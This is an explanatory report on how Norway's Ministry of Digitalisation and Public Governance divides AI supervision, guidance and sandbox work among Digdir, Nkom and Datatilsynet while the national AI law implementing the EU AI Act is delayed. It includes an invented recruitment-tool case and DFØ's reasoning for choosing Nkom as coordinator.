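# How Norway's digitalisation ministry divides AI work among its agencies

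## The ministry, its means of control and the delayed AI law

The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, DFD) is responsible for Norway's policy on information technology and electronic communications. It has been a separate ministry since 1 January 2024. Like other Norwegian ministries, it leaves most practical work to agencies, and it has divided the work on AI among three of them. The Norwegian Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) coordinates digitalisation of the public sector and promotes the use of AI through its AI Norway (KI Norge) unit. The government has chosen the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom), the telecoms regulator, to coordinate supervision under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet) enforces the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which is already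 Norwegian law.

Other bodies have smaller assignments. The ministries' digitalisation organisation (DIO), also under the digitalisation ministry, works on AI tools for the ministries' civil servants. Standard Norge, a standards body outside the state, receives a grant partly to look after Norwegian interests when international committees write AI standards.

Who is responsible for AI in Norway, and whether the agencies' roles fit together, depends largely on how far the ministry can direct its agencies and on a Norwegian AI law that the Storting, the parliament, had not passed as of December 2026.

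### How the ministry steers an agency

A Norwegian ministry directs its agencies largely by letter. A standing instruction (hovedinstruks) sets out an agency's permanent responsibilities and rarely changes; Digdir's dates from 8 January 2025. Early each year, after the Storting has passed the budget, the ministry sends the agency an allocation letter (tildelingsbrev) with its funding, goals and assignments for that year.

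Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev 2026* (2026), the letter to Digdir of 6 February, sets the agency four goals, one of which is safe, responsible and value-creating development and use of AI. Under that goal, the ministry tells Digdir to establish AI Norway and to place the AI sandbox there. The sandbox is a scheme under the AI Act in which firms develop and test AI systems under the guidance of authorities. The ministry also gives Digdir a numbered assignment to build, with Nkom and Datatilsynet, a single national portal for information and guidance on AI. Most assignments in the letter have a date, but the ministry and Digdir were to agree on one for the portal later.

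AI Norway gets only NOK 10 million for 2026 and the sandbox a further 4.8 million, out of a total of about NOK 1.32 billion. Most of the total goes to shared digital services such as electronic identity and Altinn, the state's portal for forms and reporting. The ministry lists AI Norway first among four main priorities for the year, but later describes completing the new Altinn as Digdir's most important priority, so AI Norway would presumably have to wait if staff ran short.

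In return, Digdir must account in its annual report for how AI Norway contributes to the goal. For the sandbox, the report must give the number of projects, the problems they raised and the lessons Digdir drew. The Office of the Auditor General receives a copy. Digdir also reports on other matters after the second four-month period of the year. Officials from the ministry and Digdir hold scheduled steering meetings. The ministry can also change the work between meetings, and it asks Digdir to keep enough capacity free to take on new tasks at short notice.

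Such changes usually come in supplementary letters. For example, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Supplerande tildelingsbrev nr. 1 2026* (2026) lets DIO charge up to NOK 3 million to the ministry's own budget for further AI work for the ministries. DIO must send an overview of its payments every four months. The ministry can also use a supplementary letter to give an agency a new function, as it did in 2025 when it made Digdir the secretariat for a council that sets priorities for data sharing.

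Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet also uses the allocation letter to make agencies cooperate. In its letter to Digdir, the ministry acknowledges that Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet have or can expect tasks under several of the EU's new digital laws, and that some of these tasks may partly overlap. The three signed a general cooperation agreement in 2025. For 2026, the ministry orders them to set up and run the sandbox together and to keep working out how to coordinate their guidance on AI. It puts Digdir in charge of the portal. It asks for cooperation and dialogue on guidance in general, but does not name anyone to decide if the three disagree.

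### Where the ministry's authority stops

Datatilsynet is administratively subordinate to the ministry, which passes on its budget and can set general priorities. But Article 52 of the GDPR requires every data protection authority to act with complete independence and forbids it to take instructions from anyone. The Norwegian Personal Data Act bars the government and the ministry from instructing Datatilsynet in individual cases or reversing its decisions. Appeals go to a separate board, Personvernnemnda. The minister may ask Datatilsynet to spend more time on AI guidance, but not to drop a case against a hospital that has trained a model on patient records. The minister also cannot make Datatilsynet follow a reading of the GDPR that Digdir or Nkom would find more convenient. Joint guidance from the three agencies therefore needs Datatilsynet's agreement wherever personal data are involved.

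The other limit is that each Norwegian minister answers to the Storting for their own sector, and each ministry steers the agencies in that sector. The financial regulator, Finanstilsynet, takes its allocation letter from the Ministry of Finance, and the labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, from the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion. Health regulators come under the health minister. All of these regulators are potential sector supervisors, meaning they would also supervise AI in their own fields. The digitalisation minister can propose a law that gives them duties and can negotiate with other ministers, but cannot instruct Finanstilsynet to hire people who understand credit-scoring models.

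The sectors are also preparing for the AI Act on their own. In higher education, for instance, *KI-forordningen kort fortalt* (Tranvik, Gaustad and colleagues, 2026) explains what the regulation means for universities and research.

*Karianne Tung ble ikke den digitaliseringsministeren Norge trengte* (Haraldsen, 2026) argues that Karianne Tung, minister until September 2026, was clear in public debate but neither removed obstacles to digitalisation nor gave it a direction. Arild Haraldsen, a commentator at the trade paper Computerworld, puts part of the blame on the limits of the role itself. This is one commentator's opinion, but the allocation letters support this view to some extent, since the ministry's formal orders reach only its own agencies.

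### What the AI Act asks of a country

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and leaves most enforcement to national bodies. Each country must have at least one market surveillance authority, which checks whether AI systems on the market or in use meet the Act and can order corrections. If a country has several, one must serve as the single point of contact for the public, the EU and other countries. By default, the existing product regulator is the authority for AI built into products such as machinery or lifts, and the financial regulator is the authority for financial firms. Norway's plan adds a coordinating authority, which would align the other authorities and assign cases that don't clearly belong to any of them. The government wants Nkom for that role.

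Three parts of the regulation matter most for the division of work. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, including social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It also bans employers from using AI to infer their employees' emotions. Funderud (2026) points out in *Nye KI-regler* that this last ban will come to Norway too, with exceptions; the AI Act allows such systems for medical or safety reasons. The prohibitions have applied in the EU since February 2025.

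Article 50 contains the transparency duties. A provider must ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that AI made or altered it. A similar duty covers some AI-written text on matters of public interest. These rules took effect in the EU on 2 August 2026.

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants, grading students, assessing creditworthiness or helping decide who gets public benefits. It also covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, the police, border control and the courts. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, document the systems, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before selling them. Because Annex III covers so many fields, it involves Norwegian sector supervisors under different ministers.

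The EU has since changed the timetable through its Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of simplifications that the Commission proposed in November 2025. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a political deal in May 2026, and the package passed in July. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to AKOS (2026), Slovenia's communications regulator. *AI-omnibus*, a summary by the Danish business federation Dansk Industri, gives the new dates as December 2027 for high-risk uses in fields such as employment and education, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation. The EU also moved the duty to watermark AI-generated content to December 2026 and added bans on manipulated content.

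### The draft AI law and its timetable

The AI Act does not apply automatically in Norway, which is outside the EU but takes part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). For an EU regulation to apply there, a joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries must first incorporate it into the EEA Agreement, with adaptations if necessary, and Norway must then make it part of national law. The draft AI law (KI-loven) is meant to make the AI Act part of Norwegian law.

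The ministry sent the draft out for consultation on 30 June 2025 with a deadline of 30 September, according to *Ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), the response from the national human rights institution (NIM). The consultation also covered whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The ministry received just under 150 responses. At that stage the government planned to introduce a bill in spring 2026 and have the law in force from late summer that year.

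Neither happened. In August 2026 Tung told the news agency NTB that the government would hold a consultation on the EU's simplifications in the autumn and aimed to present a bill in spring 2027. Estep (2026), in *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter*, also reports that Tung said progress depended on negotiations with the EU over adaptations and on incorporation into the EEA Agreement.

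The ministry kept the first part of that promise by opening the consultation on 30 October 2026 (Teige, 2026, *Europe’s AI Delay Reaches Norway*). The consultation does not by itself change any Norwegian rules. In its consultation paper, the ministry says the EU postponed its rules because technical standards, guidance and arrangements for national supervision were all taking longer than expected. Norway is therefore not the only country that is late in setting up supervision.

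The date of the AI Act's incorporation into the EEA Agreement is less certain. In June 2026 the Storting's information service on EU affairs still considered it unclear, according to Estep. The same month the foreign minister was due to brief parliament's European Committee on the follow-up of the EU's digital simplification package, according to the meeting's briefing pack (Stortinget, 2026). In a December 2024 note on europalov.no, a site that tracks EU legislation for Norwegian readers, the ministry concludes that the act also needs a constitutional reservation under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement. Norway uses this reservation when it cannot be bound until the Storting has consented, typically because an act requires a change in the law.

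The adaptations are substantive because the AI Act gives some powers directly to the European Commission, and EU institutions do not normally exercise such powers over companies in Norway. For example, a set of rules from July 2026 governs how the Commission evaluates general-purpose AI models and fines their providers. The ministry was still assessing these rules, according to a note updated on 12 November (europalov.no, *KI-forordningen*, 2026). The usual solution is to give such powers to the EFTA Surveillance Authority, which oversees the EEA countries outside the EU, but the parties have to negotiate this.

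### What applies in the meantime

The AI Act's duties are therefore not yet binding in Norway, and no Norwegian agency can enforce them. Norwegian companies must still follow them if their AI systems are for use in the EU. In the interview with Estep, Tung denied that the delay left a free-for-all, arguing that Norway was well equipped with technology-neutral rules such as data protection law, the penal code and the copyright act.

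That is correct but incomplete. In Sweden, the AI Act forbids an employer to use software that reads the emotions of call-centre staff. In Norway, the employer would need a legal basis under the GDPR, which is difficult to find for data of this kind, and would have to follow the Working Environment Act's rules on monitoring employees. Datatilsynet could investigate and stop the project, but it would have to argue the case on the facts, whereas a Swedish authority could cite the ban. Some of the AI Act's duties also have no equivalent in the three laws that Tung listed, which contain no general requirement to label synthetic images, or to test and document a recruitment system before putting it on the market.

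The EU's own postponement has made Norway's delay less serious than it looked in 2025. If the Storting passes a bill in 2027 and the EEA negotiations are finished by then, Norway could have its law in place before the Annex III duties begin that December. For now, the gap between Norwegian and EU law is mainly in the prohibitions, the transparency duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The ministry has also used the delay to reopen part of the design, ordering a new review in May 2026 of who should supervise what.

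### A new minister

Torgeir Micaelsen took over from Tung on 11 September 2026, in a reshuffle that also changed the ministers for transport, research and climate, as kode24's *Torgeir Micaelsen er vår nye digitaliseringsminister* (2026) reported. He had been Tung's state secretary, a junior minister, in 2024–2025 before moving to the Ministry of Finance. At the handover, he stressed that AI also has many negative sides and needs clear limits, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*.

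Micaelsen has so far followed Tung's plan for the AI law, and the October consultation came in the season Tung had promised, but the ministry has added other AI measures. On 5 October it announced a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places and an expert group to advise on permanent rules (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Vil innføre midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller*, 2026). A week later, Urke (2026) reported in *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* that the government was working on a strategy for AI safety, while researchers warned of AI-driven cyberattacks and biological threats. On 13 November the ministry announced another expert group, which is to work quickly on what AI means for fundamental security interests (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, *Skal vurdere konsekvensen av KI for grunnleggende sikkerhetsinteresser*, 2026).

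Micaelsen also wants a new national AI strategy. The current one dates from 2020 (Jørgenrud, 2026, *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*), so it is older than both the AI Act and the ministry. In early November the minister asked the public how ambitious Norway should be. *Ber om dine innspill til norsk KI-politikk* (Rognsvåg, 2026) quotes Micaelsen as saying that widespread use of AI raises new questions of security, power and control.

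## What Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet each do on AI

Most of the agencies' AI assignments date from 27 June 2025, when the ministry sent Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet a supplementary letter each. Parts of the letters are identical, so each agency could see what the ministry wanted from the others. The agencies can already carry out their assignments to give advice, publish guidance and bring firms and researchers together, but they need the AI law before they can enforce the AI Act.

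Digdir has started most of its AI work, while Nkom is still mostly preparing. Datatilsynet already supervises AI, but only where a system uses personal data.

### Digdir and AI Norway

According to its *Årsrapport 2025*, Digdir had 475 employees in 2025 and spent about 82% of its resources on shared digital services. It coordinates the public sector mainly through surveys, advice and grants. For example, it reported to the ministry that it registered more than 550 public-sector digitalisation measures in 2025, only 30 of which explicitly mentioned AI.

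Digdir worked on AI before AI Norway existed. It lent one person to the secretariat of an expert group that wrote a practical guide to AI assistants at work, which the minister received in June 2025. It also built Kunnskapsassistenten, an AI tool that collects and structures information from public sources, and tested it with staff from several ministries. Digdir has left the ministry to decide who should pay for developing the tool further.

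In its June letter to Digdir, *Tildelingsbrev 2025* (2025), the ministry (DFD) ordered the agency to have AI Norway running by August 2026. The unit is to promote AI and give guidance on it in both the public and the private sector. It is also to connect public bodies, businesses and researchers, and to collect and spread practical experience with AI. The ministry also asked Digdir to list its existing AI work, with the number of staff-years, and to propose by 4 August which resources it could move to the new unit.

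Digdir delivered its recommendation on how to organise and lead AI Norway on the deadline, 14 November 2025. On 1 December it set up an interim unit of technical, legal and administrative specialists, some on loan from other parts of the agency. Tung launched AI Norway in June 2026 with its director, Hans Christian Holte, who previously led Nav, the labour and welfare administration. Tung said it was for organisations that do not know whether they are allowed to use AI or where to begin, or that cannot afford consultants, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Slik blir KI Norge*.

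Holte also wants AI Norway to advise the government on AI policy and take part in public debate. Holte told Kragh (2026), in *DIG-partner with new body to promote fast and ethical AI-use*, that the unit would grow gradually, stay fairly small and work largely through others. The 2026 budget is consistent with a small unit, since AI Norway's own NOK 10 million has to cover both salaries and development costs. Even if all of it went to salaries, it would pay for only nine people at Digdir's average wage cost in 2025, about NOK 1.1 million per staff-year.

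The government has proposed NOK 45.1 million for 2027, including 30 million in new money for AI safety. AI Norway would evaluate AI models and advise on their risks and on which models suit which purposes, partly with methods and tests from abroad. Lasse Ruud, who runs the AI company PowerAI, asks in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* (2026) which part of this work Norway needs to do itself. He suggests one useful task: if twenty municipalities are considering similar products, one thorough test could spare the other nineteen the work. AI Norway has also begun working with Digital Norway, which has a platform for online courses. Their first joint product is a short guide for organisations that buy AI systems.

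All of this is advice. Digdir has an inspectorate, but it checks whether websites and apps are accessible to people with disabilities, and the government does not plan to make Digdir an AI supervisor. The AI law matters to Digdir mainly because of the AI sandbox.

### Nkom

Nkom's role depends much more on the law. In DFD's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 2 2025* (2025), the ministry gives Nkom four main tasks as coordinating authority:

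- Promote uniform practice. Nkom is to help Norwegian authorities understand and apply the AI rules in the same way, so that a bank and a hospital do not get different answers to the same question.
- Help with hard questions. Other market surveillance authorities can turn to Nkom when a case raises especially complex technical or legal problems.
- Advise on inspections. Nkom is to guide other authorities on how to plan and conduct them, and to lend them experts if necessary.
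- Assign cases with no clear owner. When a case falls outside the existing authorities' fields, or its sector is unclear, Nkom decides who should handle it and can take the case itself.

Nkom could already offer advice and experts to other agencies, but those agencies have no AI Act inspections to carry out for now. Assigning cases would mean deciding what another agency must do. Many of the likely sector supervisors answer to other ministries, so Nkom will need legal authority to assign cases to them, or agreement from the agencies and ministries concerned.

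Nkom is also to be Norway's contact point for EU bodies and for authorities in other countries. It would represent Norway in the relevant forums and pass information between them and Norwegian authorities. The EU will partly decide how fully Nkom can take part before the AI Act enters the EEA Agreement. The ministry acknowledges this problem in the same letter when discussing the Digital Services Act, the EU's regulation of online platforms, which Nkom will also coordinate. It asks Nkom to join the European board for that regulation early if the EU opens it to Norway.

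Nkom was to prepare in the meantime, and the Storting gave it an extra NOK 2.6 million in 2025 for work on both regulations. The ministry asked Nkom to propose by 14 November 2025 how the market surveillance authorities should cooperate, and to say whether they needed a permanent AI network. It had already decided that Nkom would lead such a network for the Digital Services Act.

In a March 2025 press release, *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway*, the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance said that Nkom would monitor AI systems together with the sector authorities. The government also chose Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, to accredit the independent firms that assess certain high-risk systems under the AI Act before they go on sale. The choice of sector authorities has been open again since the review of May 2026.

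### Datatilsynet

Datatilsynet is the only one of the three that can stop an AI project today. Under the GDPR it can demand documents, inspect an organisation, order it to delete data or stop using them, and impose fines. These powers cover both the training and the use of AI, but only when personal data are involved, so a system that inspects welds from photographs would normally fall outside them.

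DFD's *Tildelingsbrev Datatilsynet 2025* (2025) repeats that Datatilsynet supervises and advises on data protection, and adds the agency's share of the joint work with Digdir and Nkom. It gives Datatilsynet no new supervisory powers.

Datatilsynet plans to combine guidance, inspections on its own initiative and participation in public debate, according to its *Strategi for arbeidet med kunstig intelligens* (2024). It prioritises cases that strongly affect individuals or society, because these can set precedents and serve as a basis for guidance. By 2024 it had experience of inspecting algorithms and had developed specific criteria for AI. It plans to bring in outside experts where its staff lack the necessary knowledge.

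Datatilsynet's other main tool is the privacy sandbox, which has run since 2020. The government created it as part of the national AI strategy, according to *Regulatory Sandbox on AI* (2025), an entry in the OECD's policy database. Datatilsynet selects projects that raise questions many organisations share, works through the legal problems with the participants and publishes what it learns. Participants get advice but no exemption from the GDPR. In the 2025 allocation letter on Regjeringen, the government's website, the ministry set aside NOK 6 million of Datatilsynet's budget for the sandbox and opened it to both public and private organisations.

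The sandbox now covers privacy-friendly innovation in general, and some recent projects are only loosely related to AI. In February 2026 Datatilsynet published reports from a joint sandbox with Finanstilsynet. One examined how far payment companies may share data to prevent and investigate fraud. Others dealt with data from BankID, the electronic identity used by Norwegian banks, and with a channel for reporting insurance fraud.

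AI also affects Datatilsynet's ordinary casework. In its annual report for 2025, Datatilsynet says that complaints from individuals rose by 105% from the year before and that people used AI tools to write many of them. These complaints are often more complex and take longer to handle.

### The joint assignments

The ministry gave the three agencies two joint assignments in June 2025, on the AI sandbox and on guidance, and added a third, the portal, in 2026. According to Digdir, the agencies manage the sandbox and the guidance work under their August 2025 cooperation agreement.

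Digdir leads the work on the AI sandbox. The ministry asked for a structure in which all three agencies take part in decisions and wanted the sandbox to benefit start-ups and small and medium-sized companies in particular. Datatilsynet is to join projects that use personal data and monitor that use. The agencies delivered their recommendation on 14 November 2025 and continued to develop and pilot the sandbox for the rest of the year.

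They had to design it before the EU finished its rules. The Commission presented a draft of the detailed rules on 2 December 2025 and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2487* (2026). The Norwegian plans may therefore need changes.

The AI sandbox would offer providers more than Datatilsynet's sandbox does. *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*, a Digdir presentation by Schultz, lists some benefits for providers whose systems are not yet on the market. Participants can use the results when they have to show that their systems meet the AI Act. They can also reuse personal data to develop and test systems for certain purposes, such as public health or better public services. They get some protection from fines too, but under the Act this applies only if they follow the authorities' guidance in good faith, and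 they remain liable for damage.

These legal benefits can't exist in Norway until the AI law is in force. In its 2026 speech *Japanese/Norwegian B2B conference on industrial AI*, the government already listed a regulatory sandbox among the things AI Norway offers. But for now, the agencies can offer only a pilot with joint advice, not the sandbox that the AI Act describes.

Nkom leads the work on dividing AI guidance among the agencies. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet gave all three a guidance role: Datatilsynet on data protection, Nkom on the AI Act, and AI Norway on responsible development and use of AI more broadly. It then asked them to work out the boundaries themselves. A joint working group drew up a recommendation in autumn 2025. AI Norway's interim unit got its own guidance team, and the agencies set up a permanent group to work on the subject. The boundaries were evidently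 still not final in February 2026, when the ministry asked for more work on them.

The portal is online. Digdir had promised that the first guidance services would be available there when AI Norway opened. Digdir presents the portal in KI Norge's *Artificial Intelligence for Norwegian Public Sector*, a description written for language models, as serving employees and decision-makers in public bodies with articles, step-by-step guides and examples of AI in use. That is narrower than the national portal the ministry ordered. The description also presents a sandbox page as a place to explore AI tools, which is not what the AI Act means by a sandbox.

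### An invented example: a recruitment tool

In an invented case, a start-up builds a tool that ranks job applicants. It trains the model on old applications from several employers, including CVs and information on who got the job. It then sells the tool to a municipality that receives hundreds of applications for nursing home jobs. The tool ranks an applicant with a foreign degree near the bottom, and the municipality turns her down.

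Today, the start-up first needs to know whether it may use the old applications, since people sent them in for another purpose. This is a GDPR question, so the start-up should ask Datatilsynet, through the ordinary guidance service or by applying to the privacy sandbox. It can ask Nkom about the AI Act, which currently applies to it only if it also sells the tool in the EU. The municipality can start with AI Norway and its guide for buyers. None of the agencies can approve the tool in advance.

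Suppose the start-up asks whether it may use data on ethnic background to check if the tool treats foreign applicants unfairly. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, with some exceptions. The AI Act will allow it for detecting bias in high-risk systems, under strict conditions. The start-up may therefore get part of the answer from Datatilsynet and part from Nkom. Only Datatilsynet can enforce the GDPR, but the ministry has not said which agency should give the start-up a complete answer.

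Datatilsynet can inspect the start-up and the municipality. It can check whether the tool was trained legally, whether the municipality assessed the privacy risks and whether a person really considered the applications. It cannot demand the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires, and Nkom has no power to inspect the tool.

The applicant has to choose where to complain according to what she thinks went wrong:

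- Datatilsynet handles complaints about the use of her data, and she can appeal its decision to Personvernnemnda.
- The Discrimination Tribunal (Diskrimineringsnemnda) can decide whether the municipality discriminated against her and can award compensation.
- The Parliamentary Ombud (Sivilombudet) can examine the hiring process and criticise the municipality, but cannot overturn the appointment.

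The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. It is unclear whether this rule applies here if an employee looked at the ranking but almost always followed it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same could be true of ranking applicants, depending on how the municipality used the ranking.

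Under the draft law, recruitment is a high-risk use of AI. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the start-up must meet them and would normally do the conformity assessment itself. The municipality must oversee how the tool works and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

The start-up would ask Nkom about these duties and could apply to the AI sandbox, but only before putting the tool on the market. Datatilsynet would take part because the tool uses personal data. It is not settled how the AI sandbox will relate to Datatilsynet's own, or which one a company like this should choose. The start-up could be allowed to reuse the old job applications in the AI sandbox if a recruitment tool for a municipality counts as improving public services, but it is not clear that it does.

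It is also unclear which authority would inspect the tool under the AI Act. Arbeidstilsynet is a natural candidate because the tool concerns employment, but it mainly supervises conditions for people who already have a job. If no authority were clearly responsible, Nkom would assign the case or take it itself. Datatilsynet would keep its powers under the GDPR, so two authorities could inspect the same tool and ask for different changes.

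The applicant would gain the right to ask the municipality to explain the tool's role in its decision, and the right to complain to a market surveillance authority that someone had broken the AI Act. It is unclear which authority that would be until Norway decides who supervises recruitment tools. She could still use the existing complaint routes, and the new complaint would not by itself reopen the appointment.

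The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. But the original text gives providers and users of systems intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. If Norway keeps that rule, the municipality could use a tool it bought today for several years before the high-risk requirements applied.

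## The case that the division is coherent

As the example shows, several authorities could deal with a single recruitment tool. The government plans for existing regulators to supervise AI in their own fields and for Nkom to make sure they apply the rules consistently. When the government announced this plan in March 2025, Tung linked it to public confidence in AI and called for a "robust national governance structure", according to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance. Tung also expected cooperation between Digdir, Nkom and Datatilsynet to streamline national work on AI.

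The detailed reasoning comes from *Governance structure for the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) by the Norwegian Agency for Public and Financial Management (DFØ), which advises on how to organise the state. DFØ belongs to the Ministry of Finance, so it had no obvious stake in which of the digitalisation ministry's agencies got the job.

### How DFØ made its comparison

DFØ analysed the AI Act and related legislation and held 24 interviews, from more than 37 requests, with ministries, regulators, industry associations, local government and one manufacturer, Microsoft Norway. Few interviewees had a clear idea of how Norway should organise supervision, and DFØ acknowledges that they were not representative. It used the interviews mainly to learn about skills, resources and earlier experience with supervision, so its conclusions depend more on its own legal analysis and knowledge of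 Norwegian administration than on the interviews.

Digdir was both a candidate and DFØ's partner on the project. It helped interpret the AI Act and find out what other European countries were planning. That could have biased the comparison, but DFØ took responsibility for the recommendations and advised against Digdir.

A more serious limitation is that DFØ started from a two-level model, with a coordinator and sector supervisors, which a working group from several ministries had already proposed. DFØ compared candidates for coordinator but did not examine in depth whether one authority should do all the supervision, so its report is better evidence for choosing Nkom than for the model itself. DFØ also left open who should supervise the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and education.

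### The four candidates

DFØ judged each candidate on six criteria: how well it would serve the purposes of the AI Act, its independence from politicians, possible conflicts with its other roles, its expertise, the cost, and how easily it could start work and adapt later.

In principle, a new body would have suited the task best. It would have a clear role from the start, and the state could design it for coordination, whereas existing agencies tend to put their own sector's work first. But nobody knew how much work there would be or which specialists it would need, and it would probably be too small at first to justify its own administration. Norway would also have to decide where to put it, which DFØ knew from experience was difficult. One compromise was to start with a separate unit inside an existing regulator, and the unit could become independent later.

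Datatilsynet had enforced a large EU regulation since 2018, combined guidance with inspections and run a sandbox, but it had little experience with product safety or technical standards. It had about 60 full-time positions and was already short of resources. Interviewees from industry, health and other parts of the public sector questioned whether an authority known for defending privacy would give enough weight to innovation or public health.

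DFØ did not fully accept this last objection. It pointed out that the AI Act names data protection authorities as possible supervisors of AI in policing, border control and the courts. But it concluded that Datatilsynet would struggle to gain acceptance as an impartial AI supervisor, whether or not the doubts were justified.

Digdir, which had about 380 employees at the time, knew more about AI than most state agencies and could move staff to new tasks fairly quickly. It had also coordinated work across the public sector. But it had little supervisory experience outside its accessibility inspectorate, and providing national digital services could conflict with the new role.

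Nkom had about 170 employees and was already a product regulator. It checks that radio and telecoms equipment has gone through a conformity assessment and has the right documents and labels, and much of the AI Act works the same way. It had also taken part in European standardisation and knew cybersecurity well. But it had little experience with sandboxes or with organisations that use AI, especially municipalities. About 90% of its staff work in Lillesand, a small town on the south coast, where recruiting specialists may take longer. Nkom had also just become responsible for supervising data centres, so more new tasks could strain its capacity.

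### Why DFØ chose Nkom

DFØ considered none of the four ideal. It advised against a new body because of the cost, the difficulty of recruiting and the uncertainty about the work. An existing agency could start sooner, and the government could more easily change the arrangement later.

The choice among the three agencies depended on what DFØ regarded as the coordinator's main task. DFØ expected guidance to take most of the time in the first few years, which would have favoured Digdir or Datatilsynet. But it gave more weight to supervision, which it saw as the core of the role in the long run. That made Nkom the natural choice, since it could in principle begin supervising as soon as the function existed.

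To make up for Nkom's weaknesses, DFØ recommended that the three agencies share the guidance work and run the AI sandbox together. It suggested putting identical instructions in their allocation letters, which the ministry largely did in June 2025. DFØ also proposed a user board where municipalities, businesses, consumers and equality organisations could explain what help they needed.

DFØ wanted the government to reconsider the arrangement after perhaps three to five years of experience. One option would be to gather AI supervision in one place, possibly together with supervision under other EU rules. DFØ was therefore making a modest case for Nkom, as a starting point that Norway could change. The ministry's new review in May 2026 came earlier than DFØ had envisaged, before anyone had experience of enforcing the law.

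### A separate role for accreditation

DFØ recommended dividing the job of approving the independent firms that will check some high-risk systems. Norsk akkreditering would assess and then monitor the firms, while the sector authorities would formally appoint them and register them with the EU. Nkom would appoint firms in areas without a market surveillance authority.

Norway already does this for pressure equipment. A firm that wants to test such equipment gets a certificate from Norsk akkreditering and sends it with an application to the Directorate for Civil Protection, which can then appoint the firm. DFØ saw no need to build a second system for AI, and the government gave the same reason when it chose Norsk akkreditering. This is probably the least controversial part of the plan. It adds another body, but that body has a narrow task and wouldn't compete with Nkom for cases. DFØ expected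 fees to pay for most of the work.

### Step one: every sector uses AI

The argument for the model starts from the variety of AI systems. DFØ expects at least 12 Norwegian regulators to get new duties under the AI Act, which builds on product safety law. They include the authorities for medical products, railways, shipping, buildings and the offshore industry, as well as Finanstilsynet. A single AI regulator would have to understand all these fields or depend on the people who do.

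One objection is that many of these regulators may have little to do. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that only 5–15% of AI systems would be high-risk. A 2023 study that DFØ cites looked at more than 100 systems and found that 18% were high-risk and about 40% were unclear. Some regulators told DFØ that the AI Act mattered little to them in the short term and that they saw little point in building special expertise.

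DFØ replies that they would not all have to. A regulator with few AI cases could borrow experts from Nkom or buy technical tests from outside, and still make the decision itself. This is reasonable, but it makes the model depend heavily on Nkom having experts to lend.

### Step two: sector supervisors know the risks

A medical device regulator already knows how a faulty scanner can harm a patient and what evidence to demand from the manufacturer. If the scanner contains AI, the same regulator can consider the software and the rest of the device together. A separate AI authority would need to learn these things or ask the medical regulator.

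In its consultation response, the Norwegian Radiation and Nuclear Safety Authority (DSA, 2025) gives the example of AI that interprets medical images, which can indirectly affect whether exposing a patient to radiation is justified and how low the dose can be. DSA supports Nkom as coordinator and offers to help in this field. But it wants clear routines for cooperation and a clearer account of which sector authorities take part and what each is responsible for.

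Regulators that know their sector well may still lack expertise in AI, however. In 2023, nine out of ten central government agencies that tried to recruit IT specialists had trouble doing so, according to Statistics Norway figures cited by DFØ. DFØ questions whether so many regulators can realistically build up specialist technical and legal expertise. It suggests borrowing or buying help, which would reduce the problem, but a regulator would still need someone who can judge the experts' work.

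The argument also has less force where no product regulator exists. In its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), Nav, the labour and welfare administration, points to AI that helps decide who gets public benefits, which it might develop itself. The ministry's 2025 draft made Nkom the supervisor for this and the other Annex III areas without a designated authority, unless the government decided otherwise. That filled the gap, but with a telecoms regulator that has little experience of welfare. In such areas Nkom would be the main supervisor as well as the coordinator.

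### Step three: a coordinator can supply expertise and consistency

If AI experts are scarce, it makes sense to put some of them where all the regulators can use them. To illustrate the cost, DFØ assumed two extra positions at each of 12 regulators, five at Nkom for coordination and supervision, and five for the sandbox. These 34 positions would cost just under NOK 60 million a year. At that rate, the extra NOK 2.6 million that Nkom received in 2025 would pay for fewer than two positions, so Nkom will need much more money before it can fill its role in the model.

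Consistency matters most to companies whose products cross sectors. TEK Norge, the technology industry's trade body, describes in its *Høringssvar* a single platform that handles recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification. If each use had a different supervisor, the company offering the platform could get conflicting answers, or firms could look for the most lenient authority. TEK Norge supports Nkom as coordinator but wants it to supervise all the Annex III areas. It also asks for written guidance within ten working days after a first breach, and 30 days to correct breaches that companies report themselves.

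Under the AI Act, a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, including those on independence, must supervise AI in policing, border control, the courts and democratic processes. The ministry can instruct Nkom in most fields, so Nkom would need stronger guarantees of independence before it could take over these areas. Giving Nkom everything in Annex III would therefore require a legal change, although it would be simpler for companies.

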